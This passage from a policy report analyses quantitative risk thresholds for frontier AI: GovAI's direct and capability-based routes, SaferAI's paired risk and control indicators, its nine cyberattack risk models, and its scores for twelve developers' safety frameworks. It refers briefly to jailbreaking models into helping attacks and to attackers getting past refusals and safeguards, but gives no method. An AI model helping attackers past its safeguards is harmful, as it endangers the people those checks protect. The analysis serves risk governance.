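The first three scores are nearly equal, so the survey gives no reason to prefer one of these methods. Participants agreed more strongly (0.82) that limits from other industries might not apply to AI. People can consistently support adapting a limit while doubting that it would work unchanged.

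The experts were clearer about the form of a limit, wanting a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and different limits for different harms (1.22). But they were not asked to choose a number, so the survey cannot show whether experts would accept 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 billion. Schuett and colleagues also warn that they never asked whether thresholds were appropriate, and that the survey may have implied they were. Some of the 45 participants in an accompanying public consultation doubted that anyone could agree on how to determine the probabilities.

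### Who should set the level

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung prefer that regulators set the threshold, because a developer gains from a lax limit while the harm falls largely on people outside the company. A regulator has better incentives and more legitimacy to decide for the public. Raman and colleagues add that tolerance for risk differs between countries and institutions, so companies should not set the threshold alone. IAPS, which would also accept an industry body, is concerned that one company's strict limit may achieve little if its rivals do not adopt it.

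Participants in the 2024 survey firmly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and leaned against letting governments alone do so (−0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Some cautioned that members of the public may lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. This objection is stronger against asking the public how likely an attack is than against asking how much risk they are willing to bear.

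## How GovAI would use risk thresholds in decisions

A developer can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk of each new model and comparing it with the threshold. It can also use the threshold indirectly, by working out in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous and then testing models for them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung drew this distinction in June 2024. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

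### The direct route

The direct route is a loop:

1. Before a high-stakes step such as training or release, the developer estimates how likely the model is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be.
2. It compares the estimate with the limit.
3. If the estimate is too high, it adds safeguards and estimates the risk again.
4. It repeats this until the estimate falls below the limit.

Before training there is no model to test, so the developer has to forecast its abilities. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that Schuett co-wrote, suggests basing the forecast on the model's computing power, data and design. The developer would then test the model at intervals during training and again before release. After release, it would revisit the estimate if the threat changed, for example if a skilled new group of attackers appeared or someone found a new way around the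 model's refusals. The forecasts are least reliable for models specialised in fields such as biology, and for models that gain ability from extra computation while answering.

The developer can choose which safeguards to add. In the memo's hypothetical example, a new refusal technique cuts successful attempts to extract dangerous help by 10% and costs $500,000. A developer with such figures for several safeguards could look for the cheapest combination that meets the limit. Caputo and colleagues also consider letting a regulator require some safeguards whatever they cost, such as protection against theft of the model's weights. They think this may be better while nobody can measure the effect of safeguards well.

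### The indirect route

On the indirect route, the developer runs the risk model backwards. In the invented biological example, 20 groups a year attempt an attack. If the model raises each group's chance of success by *g*, and a share *s* of the groups gets past the safeguards, the expected number of extra attacks a year is

20 × *s* × *g*

and the limit is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the developer's standard safeguards stop 95% of the groups and its stronger ones stop 99.75%. Solving for *g* gives two capability thresholds:

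| Gain in each group's chance of success | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.01 percentage points | Release with standard safeguards |
| 0.01 to 0.2 percentage points | Release only with stronger safeguards |
| Above 0.2 percentage points | Hold the model back until it has better safeguards |

No trial could measure a gain of 0.01 percentage points in the success of real attacks, so the developer still has to find a test score that corresponds to that gain. SaferAI's method addresses this problem. Several participants in the OECD workshop said it is difficult to translate between limits on risk and limits on capability.

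The thresholds also depend on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues, who followed the indirect route for cyberattacks, multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use online, below 1 for a model with restricted access, and possibly above 1 for a model with published weights, because people can copy it and remove its safeguards. If the developer in the example published the weights and all 20 groups got past the safeguards, the lower threshold would fall from 0.01 to 0.0005 percentage points.

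This route lets the developer do the uncertain calculations early, when outsiders have time to check them and no finished model is awaiting release. But the calculations are still uncertain. If there are actually 60 groups, both thresholds are three times too lax, and the developer could pass every capability test without discovering the error. The risk model therefore needs regular review, even when the developer no longer consults it for each release.

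Companies may be less supportive than others of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. In the 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues, participants from outside the private sector tended to agree with this approach (0.70 on a scale from −2 to 2), while those from the private sector were close to neutral (−0.08).

### Informing a decision and determining it

A risk threshold determines a decision if an estimate above it automatically blocks the release. For now, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want thresholds only to inform decisions, because they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide a release on their own. If an estimate of 1 in 5,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true figure lies between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50,000. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 falls inside that range, so applying it automatically could block a safe model or pass a dangerous one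 because of an error in the estimate.

A risk threshold that only informs a decision can still have fixed consequences. If the estimated risk exceeds the threshold, the developer might have to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. Or it might have to run further evaluations before going ahead.

Experts in the survey supported the milder uses of risk thresholds. They agreed that thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22) and that a company should scrutinise a model further before deployment if it exceeds a threshold (1.49, the third-highest score among the 98 statements). They were neutral on average (0.00) on whether unreliable estimates rule out a strict rule, so the survey supports neither GovAI's caution nor the opposite view.

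Participants were more willing to require a pause at capability thresholds than at risk thresholds. They agreed that a company should pause development and deployment if a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place (0.83). Doubts about measurement don't fully explain the difference, because participants were about as worried about the limits of capability tests (1.21) as about the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk (1.23). If unreliable measurement is a reason not to let decisions be determined by risk estimates, it is also some reason not to let them be determined by capability tests.

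### A release on which the two routes disagree

Suppose the developer's tests suggest that a new model raises each group's chance of success by 0.008 percentage points. That is below the lower capability threshold, so the model can go out with standard safeguards. Shortly before release, a government agency tells the developer that about 50 groups are now interested in such attacks. The developer updates its direct estimate:

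| Groups | Safeguards | Extra attacks expected per year | Compared with the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Standard | 1 in 12,500 | Just below |
| 50 | Standard | 1 in 5,000 | Twice the limit |
| 50 | Stronger | 1 in 100,000 | One-tenth of the limit |

If the capability threshold permits a model's release but the direct risk estimate exceeds the risk threshold, GovAI recommends giving the capability threshold more weight. The estimate therefore does not block the release, but the developer must still take whatever action it has set for exceeding the risk threshold, such as telling the board or testing the model again.

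The developer should also recalculate the capability threshold, since it based the old one on 20 groups. With 50 groups, the threshold drops to 0.004 percentage points. The model now exceeds it and needs the stronger safeguards, so both routes lead to the same decision again. But if the developer decides that the agency's count is too speculative, it can keep the old threshold and release the model with standard safeguards while still following the recommendation.

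The routes can also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose another model raises the chance of success by 0.02 percentage points, but new evidence suggests that only two groups would try. The direct estimate is 1 in 50,000, well within the limit, while the capability threshold requires stronger safeguards. A developer that relies mainly on capability thresholds would add those safeguards. It could also recalculate the threshold, this time to relax it, and it has a commercial reason to find the new evidence convincing. To guard against this, new estimates could tighten a threshold immediately but relax it only after outside review.

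### Single and stacked limits

With a single limit, a model with a risk of 1 in 11,000 passes and one with a risk of 1 in 9,000 fails. The developer of the passing model has no further duty to make it safer, even if it could do so cheaply.

Stacked limits deal with this by adding a lower limit. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable and needs no further work. Between the two, the developer must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators, for example, pair their limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year with a lower one of 1 in 1 million.

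Critics of ALARP object that it is vague, as the imagined release illustrates. Suppose the developer adopts the stronger safeguards, which bring the risk down to 1 in 100,000, and its lower limit is 1 in 1 million, so the model is in the ALARP band. Another filter would halve the remaining risk and cost $2 million a year. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, the filter would save 0.05 expected lives a year, at $40 million per life. If society values saving a life at $10 million, the cost is four times the benefit. One developer could call that grossly disproportionate and another could disagree, and the principle doesn't settle which is right. The developer also supplies most of the figures, including how much legitimate research the filter would obstruct.

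The vagueness is a drawback, but a single limit avoids it only by requiring nothing when risk is below that limit. A regulator could reduce the vagueness by setting the value of a life and the ratio of cost to benefit that counts as grossly disproportionate. The experts surveyed supported the ALARP rule for the middle band (0.90). They were neutral on having exactly two limits (0.02) and slightly favoured more than two (0.50).

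Calling the upper limit "unacceptable" is hard to reconcile with the advice that limits should only inform decisions, unless the word applies to the true risk and the advice applies to the estimate. A developer can hold that a risk of 1 in 5,000 is unacceptable and still doubt that its model poses that much risk. That doubt is reasonable when the estimate is near the limit, but much less so when it is far above, because an estimate 100 times the limit would still exceed it even if the estimate were ten times too high. A developer could therefore respond to a moderate excess with notification and more testing, and block the release if the excess is very large.

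Caputo and colleagues would use safety buffers to account for uncertainty, so that borderline models are not placed in too low a risk category. The buffer would be wider where measurement is worse and where the possible harm is greater. With a tenfold buffer, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require an estimate below 1 in 100,000.

### Whether a limit that only informs constrains anyone

How much a risk threshold constrains a company depends mostly on who receives the risk information and what they can do with it. Further evaluations delay a release and may reveal a reason to cancel it, but they don't themselves prevent it. Notifying the board makes it harder for directors to claim ignorance later, although they share the company's interest in releasing the model. A veto held by someone outside the company does constrain it, even if that person is also free to approve a release that exceeds the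 threshold.

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It found that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits. Without these, a warning that the risk is too high may reach only people who want to proceed.

The effect of a threshold that only informs decisions also depends on which considerations may outweigh the risk estimate. If a company may consider what its rivals are doing, competition can lead it to exceed the threshold. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that safety standards could erode suddenly, when one company's defection leads many others to lower their safeguards, or gradually, through risk creep. The brief concerns companies' existing policies, but a risk threshold could erode in the same way if each company may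 set it aside for competitive reasons. A company could prevent some of this by listing in advance the reasons that can justify exceeding the threshold.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a way to hold a developer accountable for its choice. Companies that sign up commit to sending the EU's AI Office a detailed justification of why a model's risks are acceptable. They must describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, how they decided to proceed, and whether anyone outside the company contributed to the decision. A signatory that released a model above its own published risk limit would therefore have to explain in writing why it exceeded the limit.

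Using a risk threshold indirectly may constrain a developer more, because it can shape the capability thresholds that do trigger safeguards. For it to do so, the developer has to show how it derived its capability thresholds from the risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that OpenAI does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm.

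There is little practical experience to judge this approach by. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, describes the thresholds now in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Anterola and colleagues say their cyber calculation can inform where capability thresholds are set but does not determine release decisions. In principle, a threshold that only informs decisions can still constrain a developer if the responses are fixed in advance and an outsider can block a decision, but without those conditions it is closer to advice.

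### What GovAI's authors have written since

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung do not appear to have withdrawn or revised the recommendation. GovAI's web page for the paper still had the original wording in January 2026, but this is weak evidence because researchers seldom update summaries of old work. Two of the three have since helped write texts with firmer rules.

In a 2025 memo, Caputo and colleagues, including Schuett, wrote that a developer should not deploy a system if safeguards cannot reduce its risk to an acceptable level. They also reversed GovAI's order of preference and would define risk categories by quantitative estimates where possible, by harm scenarios where not, and by capabilities only where neither works. They still expect capability tests to remain the baseline for assessing risk. The memo reports on a meeting of experts and has 15 authors, including Campos, so it may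 not reflect Schuett's own view.

Anderljung helped to draft the EU code's safety chapter. Companies that sign it promise to proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment, much as on the direct route. Companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, which must include capability tiers for the main dangers, and they also take their risk estimates into account. The code therefore binds companies to their overall judgment, which the risk estimate informs. This is close to what GovAI proposed.

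Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wrote that risk thresholds should arguably play "an increasingly direct role" if estimates become more reliable. Caputo and colleagues thought cybersecurity might be ready for quantitative limits, because the field has a long history of managing risk and already has systems for reporting attacks. They found the margins of error still unacceptably large for some other risks.

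## How SaferAI would turn a risk tolerance into measurable limits

A developer that derives capability thresholds from a limit on risk soon has to work with numbers it cannot measure, such as a 0.01 percentage point increase in attackers' chance of success. In February 2025, SaferAI proposed a way around this problem that uses a risk model to connect a risk tolerance to test scores and the performance of safeguards. Ten months later, it published nine such models for cyberattacks, one of the first attempts to quantify these connections.

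### Identifying risks and setting a tolerance

Campos and colleagues propose that the developer start with published lists of AI risks. It may drop a risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it must document why. Because these lists can miss new routes to harm, testers then explore the model without being told which dangers to look for, a practice called open-ended red teaming. For example, now that models can read very long texts, one that learned little dangerous biology in training might still help with a weapon if the user supplies the relevant documents.

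The developer then builds risk models for the most severe and most probable dangers, with steps small enough to estimate, such as an AI model helping a criminal group find a flaw in a company's software.

The risk tolerance comes next. It can give numbers for both likelihood and severity, which Campos and colleagues prefer, or a number for likelihood and a description of the harm, as in SaferAI's limit of a 10% chance per year of damage to critical infrastructure. Both forms give the developer a probability to compare with its estimate.

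Campos and colleagues compare the risk tolerance to a budget. A developer that wants its next model to excel at coding could spend more of the budget on cyber risk, leaving less for other risks.

### Paired limits on models and safeguards

Engineers cannot test a model for a yearly probability of damage, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into limits on things engineers can test. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how much risk a model poses, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of misuse attempts it stops. Each KRI limit is paired with a KCI limit that the safeguards must reach if the model reaches the KRI limit.

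The most important KRI limits are capability thresholds under another name. But a KRI can also track something outside the company, such as how often criminals use AI. A developer that monitored this would notice a growing threat even if its own model stayed the same.

In an example that SaferAI labels fictional, a developer must maintain "security level 3" if its model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The requirement is meant to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1%. The security level comes from a scale that RAND, an American research institute, devised for protecting model weights against theft.

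That pair would not be enough, because good security keeps thieves away from the weights but doesn't stop a paying customer from jailbreaking the model, which means tricking it into helping with an attack. Campos and colleagues suggest separate KCIs for this, such as the model's score on a jailbreaking test or the number of jailbroken conversations per month. They add a third kind of KCI for evidence that a very capable model is safe, which matters most for misalignment. So one KRI limit may need two or three KCI limits beside it.

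### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose people make 20 attempts a year to sabotage a power grid. Each succeeds with a probability of 0.1% without AI and 1% with a certain model's help. If *p* is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − (1 − *p*)^20

Without the model, *p* is 0.1% and the yearly risk is about 2%. If every attempt has the model's help, *p* is 1% and the yearly risk is about 18%. The developer's tolerance is 10%, so the model needs safeguards.

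To find out how strong they must be, the developer works backwards. The yearly risk reaches 10% when *p* is about 0.525%. If *s* is the share of attempts that get the model's help despite the safeguards, then

*p* = 0.1% + *s* × (1% − 0.1%)

and *s* can be at most about 47%. The safeguards must therefore deny the model's help to about 53% of attempts. For a more capable model, which raises the chance of success to 3%, the same calculation gives about 85%.

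| Chance of success with the model's help (KRI) | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop (KCI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | None |
| 1% | 18% | 53% |
| 2% | 33% | 78% |
| 3% | 46% | 85% |
| 10% | 88% | 96% |

Campos and colleagues point out that any two of the tolerance, the KRI limit and the KCI limit determine the third. In the table, the KCI limit follows from the tolerance and the KRI limit. A developer whose best safeguards stop 70% of attempts can instead start from the tolerance and the KCI limit. It can then release a model only if aided attempts succeed no more than about 1.5% of the time. Campos and colleagues expect developers will usually work this way, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks and developers have more control over how capable their models are.

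Outsiders can use the third combination to infer how much risk a developer has accepted. If a developer releases the 3% model with safeguards that stop 70% of attempts, the yearly risk is about 18%, so the developer has accepted at least that much, regardless of its stated policy.

As in the biological example, the result depends on how many attackers there are. With 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the safeguards for the 1% model would have to stop about 82% of attempts.

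The share of attacks that safeguards must stop also depends on whether the tolerance covers total risk, as the 10% does here. If it covered only the attacks that the model made possible, stopping 42% of them would be enough. No safeguard could meet a tolerance of 1% for total risk, because the risk without the model is already 2%.

The developer would also have to convert a jailbreaking test score, which is based on requests, into a share of attackers before comparing it with the KCI limit. A filter that blocks 53% of harmful requests denies help to fewer than 53% of attackers, because an attacker can ask again. If each request has an independent 47% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries three times succeeds about 85% of the time.

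The KRI also needs converting, because nobody can observe a 1% chance of success in real attacks on power grids. Campos and colleagues would ask a panel of experts which tasks a model would have to complete before it raised attackers' chances by a given amount, and would use those tasks as the test. One of their examples is a rise of 10 percentage points in a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into one of America's 500 largest listed companies.

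### Working ahead of the training run, and stopping

A developer can do most of this work before the final training run, including building its risk models, setting its tolerance and calculating its pairs of limits. It can also use scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how ability grows with computing power and data, to forecast which KRI limits the new model will reach. In the example, a developer that expects its next model to reach 3% knows early that it will need safeguards that stop 85% of attempts.

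Campos and colleagues argue for starting early because some safeguards, especially strong security, take a long time to build, and because a company under pressure to meet a release date has more reason to accept weak ones. During training, the developer still has to measure the KRIs and run open-ended red teaming, and the results of either could force a change of plan. If the forecast was 1% and the model reaches 3%, safeguards designed to stop 53% of attempts leave a yearly risk of about 25%.

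The measurements continue after release because people find ways to make a model do more with better prompts and tools. Campos and colleagues want testers to try as hard as a determined attacker would, so that the tests estimate the most a model could do. They also want outsiders to check the methods.

If the safeguards cannot reach the KCI limit, the developer must pause development until they can. This rule is stricter than GovAI's, under which developers consider an estimate above the limit but are not bound by it. It is also stricter than necessary in the power-grid example. Customers cannot misuse a model that the company keeps to itself, so the company could continue training it if its security against theft were good enough. Campos and colleagues apply the rule to development because some dangers, such as loss of control, could arise during training.

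SaferAI concedes that present methods cannot rigorously show that meeting a key control indicator (KCI) limit keeps risk below the tolerance, so the halt rule is open to the estimation errors that made GovAI cautious. A firm rule can still take the decision away from people with a release date to meet, but only if someone else controls the estimate.

For that reason the framework includes governance rules. A senior manager, called the risk owner, is responsible for each risk. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the owners but does not make their decisions. The board oversees senior management, and internal auditors report to a committee of the board so that the managers they examine cannot overrule them. External auditors add expertise that the company may lack. In the example, the owner of the cyber risk would have to show that the safeguards stop 85% of attempts, and the auditors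 would check how the owner reached that figure. SaferAI also grades developers' published frameworks on steps like these.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Campos and colleagues left the hardest part, estimating the numbers in the risk models, for later. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated them for nine kinds of cyberattack. The attacks range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to espionage by a leading state, with ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large power utilities in between.

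Each risk model has the same form. Expected yearly damage is the number of attackers, times the attacks each makes in a year, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the damage from a success. For ransomware attacks on small companies without AI, the baseline is roughly

10 gangs × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step that must succeed, such as getting into the network, moving through it and encrypting the files. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.

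Even the baseline rests on limited data. Attackers publish little about their failures, and two security firms' figures for the average ransom differed by a factor of four. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that the review would catch gross errors, though it was a single test of one person.

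The next step was to estimate how AI changes each number. An earlier SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had linked one test to one number in a risk model. Murray and colleagues used two tests as KRIs, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They asked experts to assume that a given task was the hardest a model could solve, and then estimate figures such as the chance that a gang with that model would get into a small company's network.

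Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine gave estimates with ranges, discussed them with the help of experienced forecasters, and gave final estimates. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten quantities at each of five levels of ability. In its post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI says this cost $10,000 and took eight weeks for a single scenario, ransomware against small companies.

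For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. They compared its estimates with the human ones on the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was in places more than ten times Claude's. A human expert checked all of Claude's estimates for implausible values, but the comparison suggests that the results for the other eight scenarios could be much too low.

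The AI of late 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to lower expected damage in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the method. Claude tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. When they assumed an AI that could solve every task in both tests, expected damage rose well above the late-2025 level.

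Comparisons within a scenario are probably more reliable than the totals, and defenders could use them. In the ransomware scenario that the human experts estimated, gangs without AI had more trouble gaining administrator rights than moving between machines, but the order reversed for gangs using the AI of late 2025. A company that expected its attackers to use AI might therefore spend more on dividing up its network.

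The totals are very uncertain. To combine the estimates, Murray and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from the ranges and calculated the damage for each. These are the results for ransomware against small companies, using Claude's estimates:

| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely value | High estimate (95th percentile) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of late 2025 | $9 million a year | $103 million a year | $1.7 billion a year |
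| Able to solve every task in both tests | $30 million a year | $196 million a year | $2.9 billion a year |

For the AI of late 2025, the high estimate of damage is about 200 times the low one, while the most likely value only doubles between the two rows. The uncertainty about the damage from one AI system is therefore far larger than the estimated difference between a good system and a much better one.

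### Whether a developer could apply a tolerance with these models

It could not do so yet, and Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Suppose a regulator set a limit of $500 million (a figure invented for this example) on expected yearly damage from ransomware against small companies. In both rows of the table, the most likely value is well below the limit, but the high estimate is more than three times the limit. The regulator could therefore pass or fail either AI system depending on which figure it used.

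The calculation leaves out safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI, reasoning that determined people could get past the safeguards of even the best AI models. They could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gains access, much like *s* in the power-grid example. Until they do, the nine models connect KRIs to risk but don't show what the KCI limits should be, so a developer couldn't use them to judge whether its safeguards are strong enough.

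The results also can't be compared directly with SaferAI's own fictional limit, a 1% yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage. The nine models produce an average yearly loss with an uncertainty range, and an average does not show how likely a very large loss is. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss, and that their method probably underestimates rare and very large losses.

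The nine scenarios also don't add up to a total, because SaferAI chose them from 560 possible combinations of its initial categories of attacker, target and method. To apply an overall tolerance, Murray and colleagues would first work out how each scenario relates to the wider group of attacks it represents, then scale the tolerance down accordingly. They describe these steps in their methodology paper but have not carried them out.

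The choice of tests is a further weakness. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate the size of ransoms, although they doubted that either test was closely related to ransom size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench in 2025, close to the 60% in the fictional limit SaferAI published in February that year, so a KRI based on such a test can quickly stop being useful. The more capable Mythos Preview, from 2026, is hard to place on either test's scale. SaferAI is working on adding simulated networks and records of real incidents as KRIs.

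A commenter named Fabien raised a more basic objection under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. He thought experts with a full description of a model would give better estimates if SaferAI asked them directly for the total yearly damage. The step-by-step method leaves out effects that could completely change the answer. For example, if attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them, and companies that lose a lot of money will improve their defences. An expert who estimates the total can take both effects into account.

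SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. Fabien considered this a poor reason, because experts who agree on the steps but disagree about the total must disagree about how to combine the steps, and SaferAI's choice of formula hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that people asked for a total may be imagining different scenarios. It accepted that its models are too static and said it would like to check the two methods against each other, but had lacked the time and money.

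Fabien's objection is the stronger one when applying a tolerance, because a developer has to compare the total with the limit. The step-by-step method is better for choosing safeguards, because an expert's single figure for the total doesn't show which step to make harder.

GovAI took an approach closer to Fabien's in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. It asked experts for the probability that a worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer, would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. The median answer roughly tripled when the experts assumed that AI with the relevant abilities was widely available. A developer could compare these estimates directly with a risk tolerance because they give a probability for a specific level of harm. But the sample was small and the evidence behind the answers was fragmentary, so asking for the overall probability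 directly did not remove the uncertainty.

SaferAI defends publishing such rough figures by pointing to the history of nuclear power. In 1975 American regulators published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and in 1979 the regulators partly rejected its findings. But it had identified minor faults as a major source of danger, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such faults. Probabilistic estimates later became the foundation of nuclear safety regulation.

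The precedent supports publishing estimates so that others can correct them, but it gives less reason to expect the estimates to become accurate. Hackers adapt to new defences, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another SaferAI paper, warns that this quickly makes models built on past data obsolete.

SaferAI has not yet tested its nine models against real incidents. One of them predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both steals and encrypts a victim's data. Outsiders could check this prediction, and Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. However, AI and cybercrime are both changing so fast that it would be hard to prove what caused the increase.

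## SaferAI's ratings of developers' safety frameworks

SaferAI's fullest account of its ratings is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and five colleagues, published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. They scored the twelve companies that had published a framework as promised at the Seoul summit. The best framework scored 34% and the worst 8%. The highest score for setting a risk tolerance was 22%.

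### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI rates each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a developer finds and models dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers the developer's risk tolerance and the indicators that make it testable. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

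Each criterion gets one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions a practice gets 0%, and one that meets the highest standard gets 100%. The steps are smaller at the bottom so that raters can distinguish a framework that omits a practice from one that mentions it only in passing. A firm promise earns a higher mark than a phrase such as "may consider".

SaferAI gave Amazon 25% for describing a risk tolerance. Under this criterion, companies are expected to state the most risk they will accept in each domain, in words if not in numbers. Amazon's framework contains no such statement, but SaferAI treated its capability thresholds for models that "could cause severe public safety risks" as an implicit tolerance.

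One researcher gave the first marks in three of the groups, and another gave them for governance. Two more then checked all the marks for consistency. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of reasoning and supporting quotations covering all 780 marks, so a developer that disagrees with a mark can see the reasons for it.

### The overall scores

| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk tolerance alone |
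| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 3% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 7% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 54% | 39% | 23% |

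The last row describes a hypothetical company that matches the best score on each criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median. SaferAI takes this as a sign that stronger commitments are feasible, because at least one company has already made each of them. The inference is reasonable, but on 16 of the 65 criteria the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). SaferAI concedes that a company with less capable models may find it easy to publish commitments that it is under no pressure to carry out.

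Copying other developers' best practices would help most with governance, where the median score is 20% and a company that copied them all would reach 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and AI companies could adopt them. Copying would help least with risk analysis, and a company that adopted every good idea about risk tolerance would still score only 23%. SaferAI suggests that the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet, which explains some of the low marks better than others. A developer would need better methods to show that a model's risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, but it could set that limit without them.

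### What the developers say about risk tolerance

Three criteria cover how a developer defines its risk tolerance. The first is whether the developer describes its tolerance in words for every risk, the second is whether it attaches a probability to each description, and the third is whether it gives numbers for both severity and probability.

Meta scored highest on the first criterion, with 75%, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each domain. OpenAI and xAI each got 50%. No company got more than 10% on the second criterion, and all twelve got zero on the third, so Meta's 22% for risk tolerance comes almost entirely from listing those outcomes.

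The few marks SaferAI gave on the second criterion are generous. Meta got 10% for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. OpenAI got 10% for putting figures on severe harm, but xAI got nothing for doing the same. It is hard to see why Meta should score higher than xAI here, although the difference changes the overall score by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

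Two further criteria cover how the developer set its risk tolerance. The first is whether it consulted the public or regulators. Google DeepMind got 10% for saying that it draws on research and on information from industry forums, and the other eleven companies got 0%. The second is whether the developer justifies accepting more risk than industries such as aviation do. All twelve got 0%, which was almost inevitable because a company cannot compare its tolerance with aviation's if it has not stated one.

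SaferAI also looked for evidence that each developer's safeguards keep the remaining risk below its tolerance, but no company provided it. Google DeepMind came closest, scoring 50%, because it explains why particular capabilities call for particular levels of security against theft. But it scored only 4% for the tolerance itself. Its explanation may be a good argument for the safeguards, but it cannot show that they keep risk below the company's tolerance, because the company has never set one.

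Half of the companies, including Anthropic, scored 10% or less on this criterion. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse were just as scarce. SaferAI looked for targets such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and no company scored above 10% on this criterion. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 on restricted questions is such a target, but it came after the version SaferAI rated.

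SaferAI's overall scores are a poor guide to how well developers define risk thresholds, because defining a risk tolerance counts for only 7% of the total. Anthropic ranks first overall but joint fifth on risk tolerance, and publishing a complete numerical tolerance for every risk would raise its overall score by about six points.

Developers also earn marks for stating a tolerance, however lax it is. A company that said it would accept a 50% annual chance of a million deaths in every domain would earn full marks on all three definition criteria. Like every rated developer, it would get no marks for justifying its choice.

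### The rounds of 2024 and July 2025

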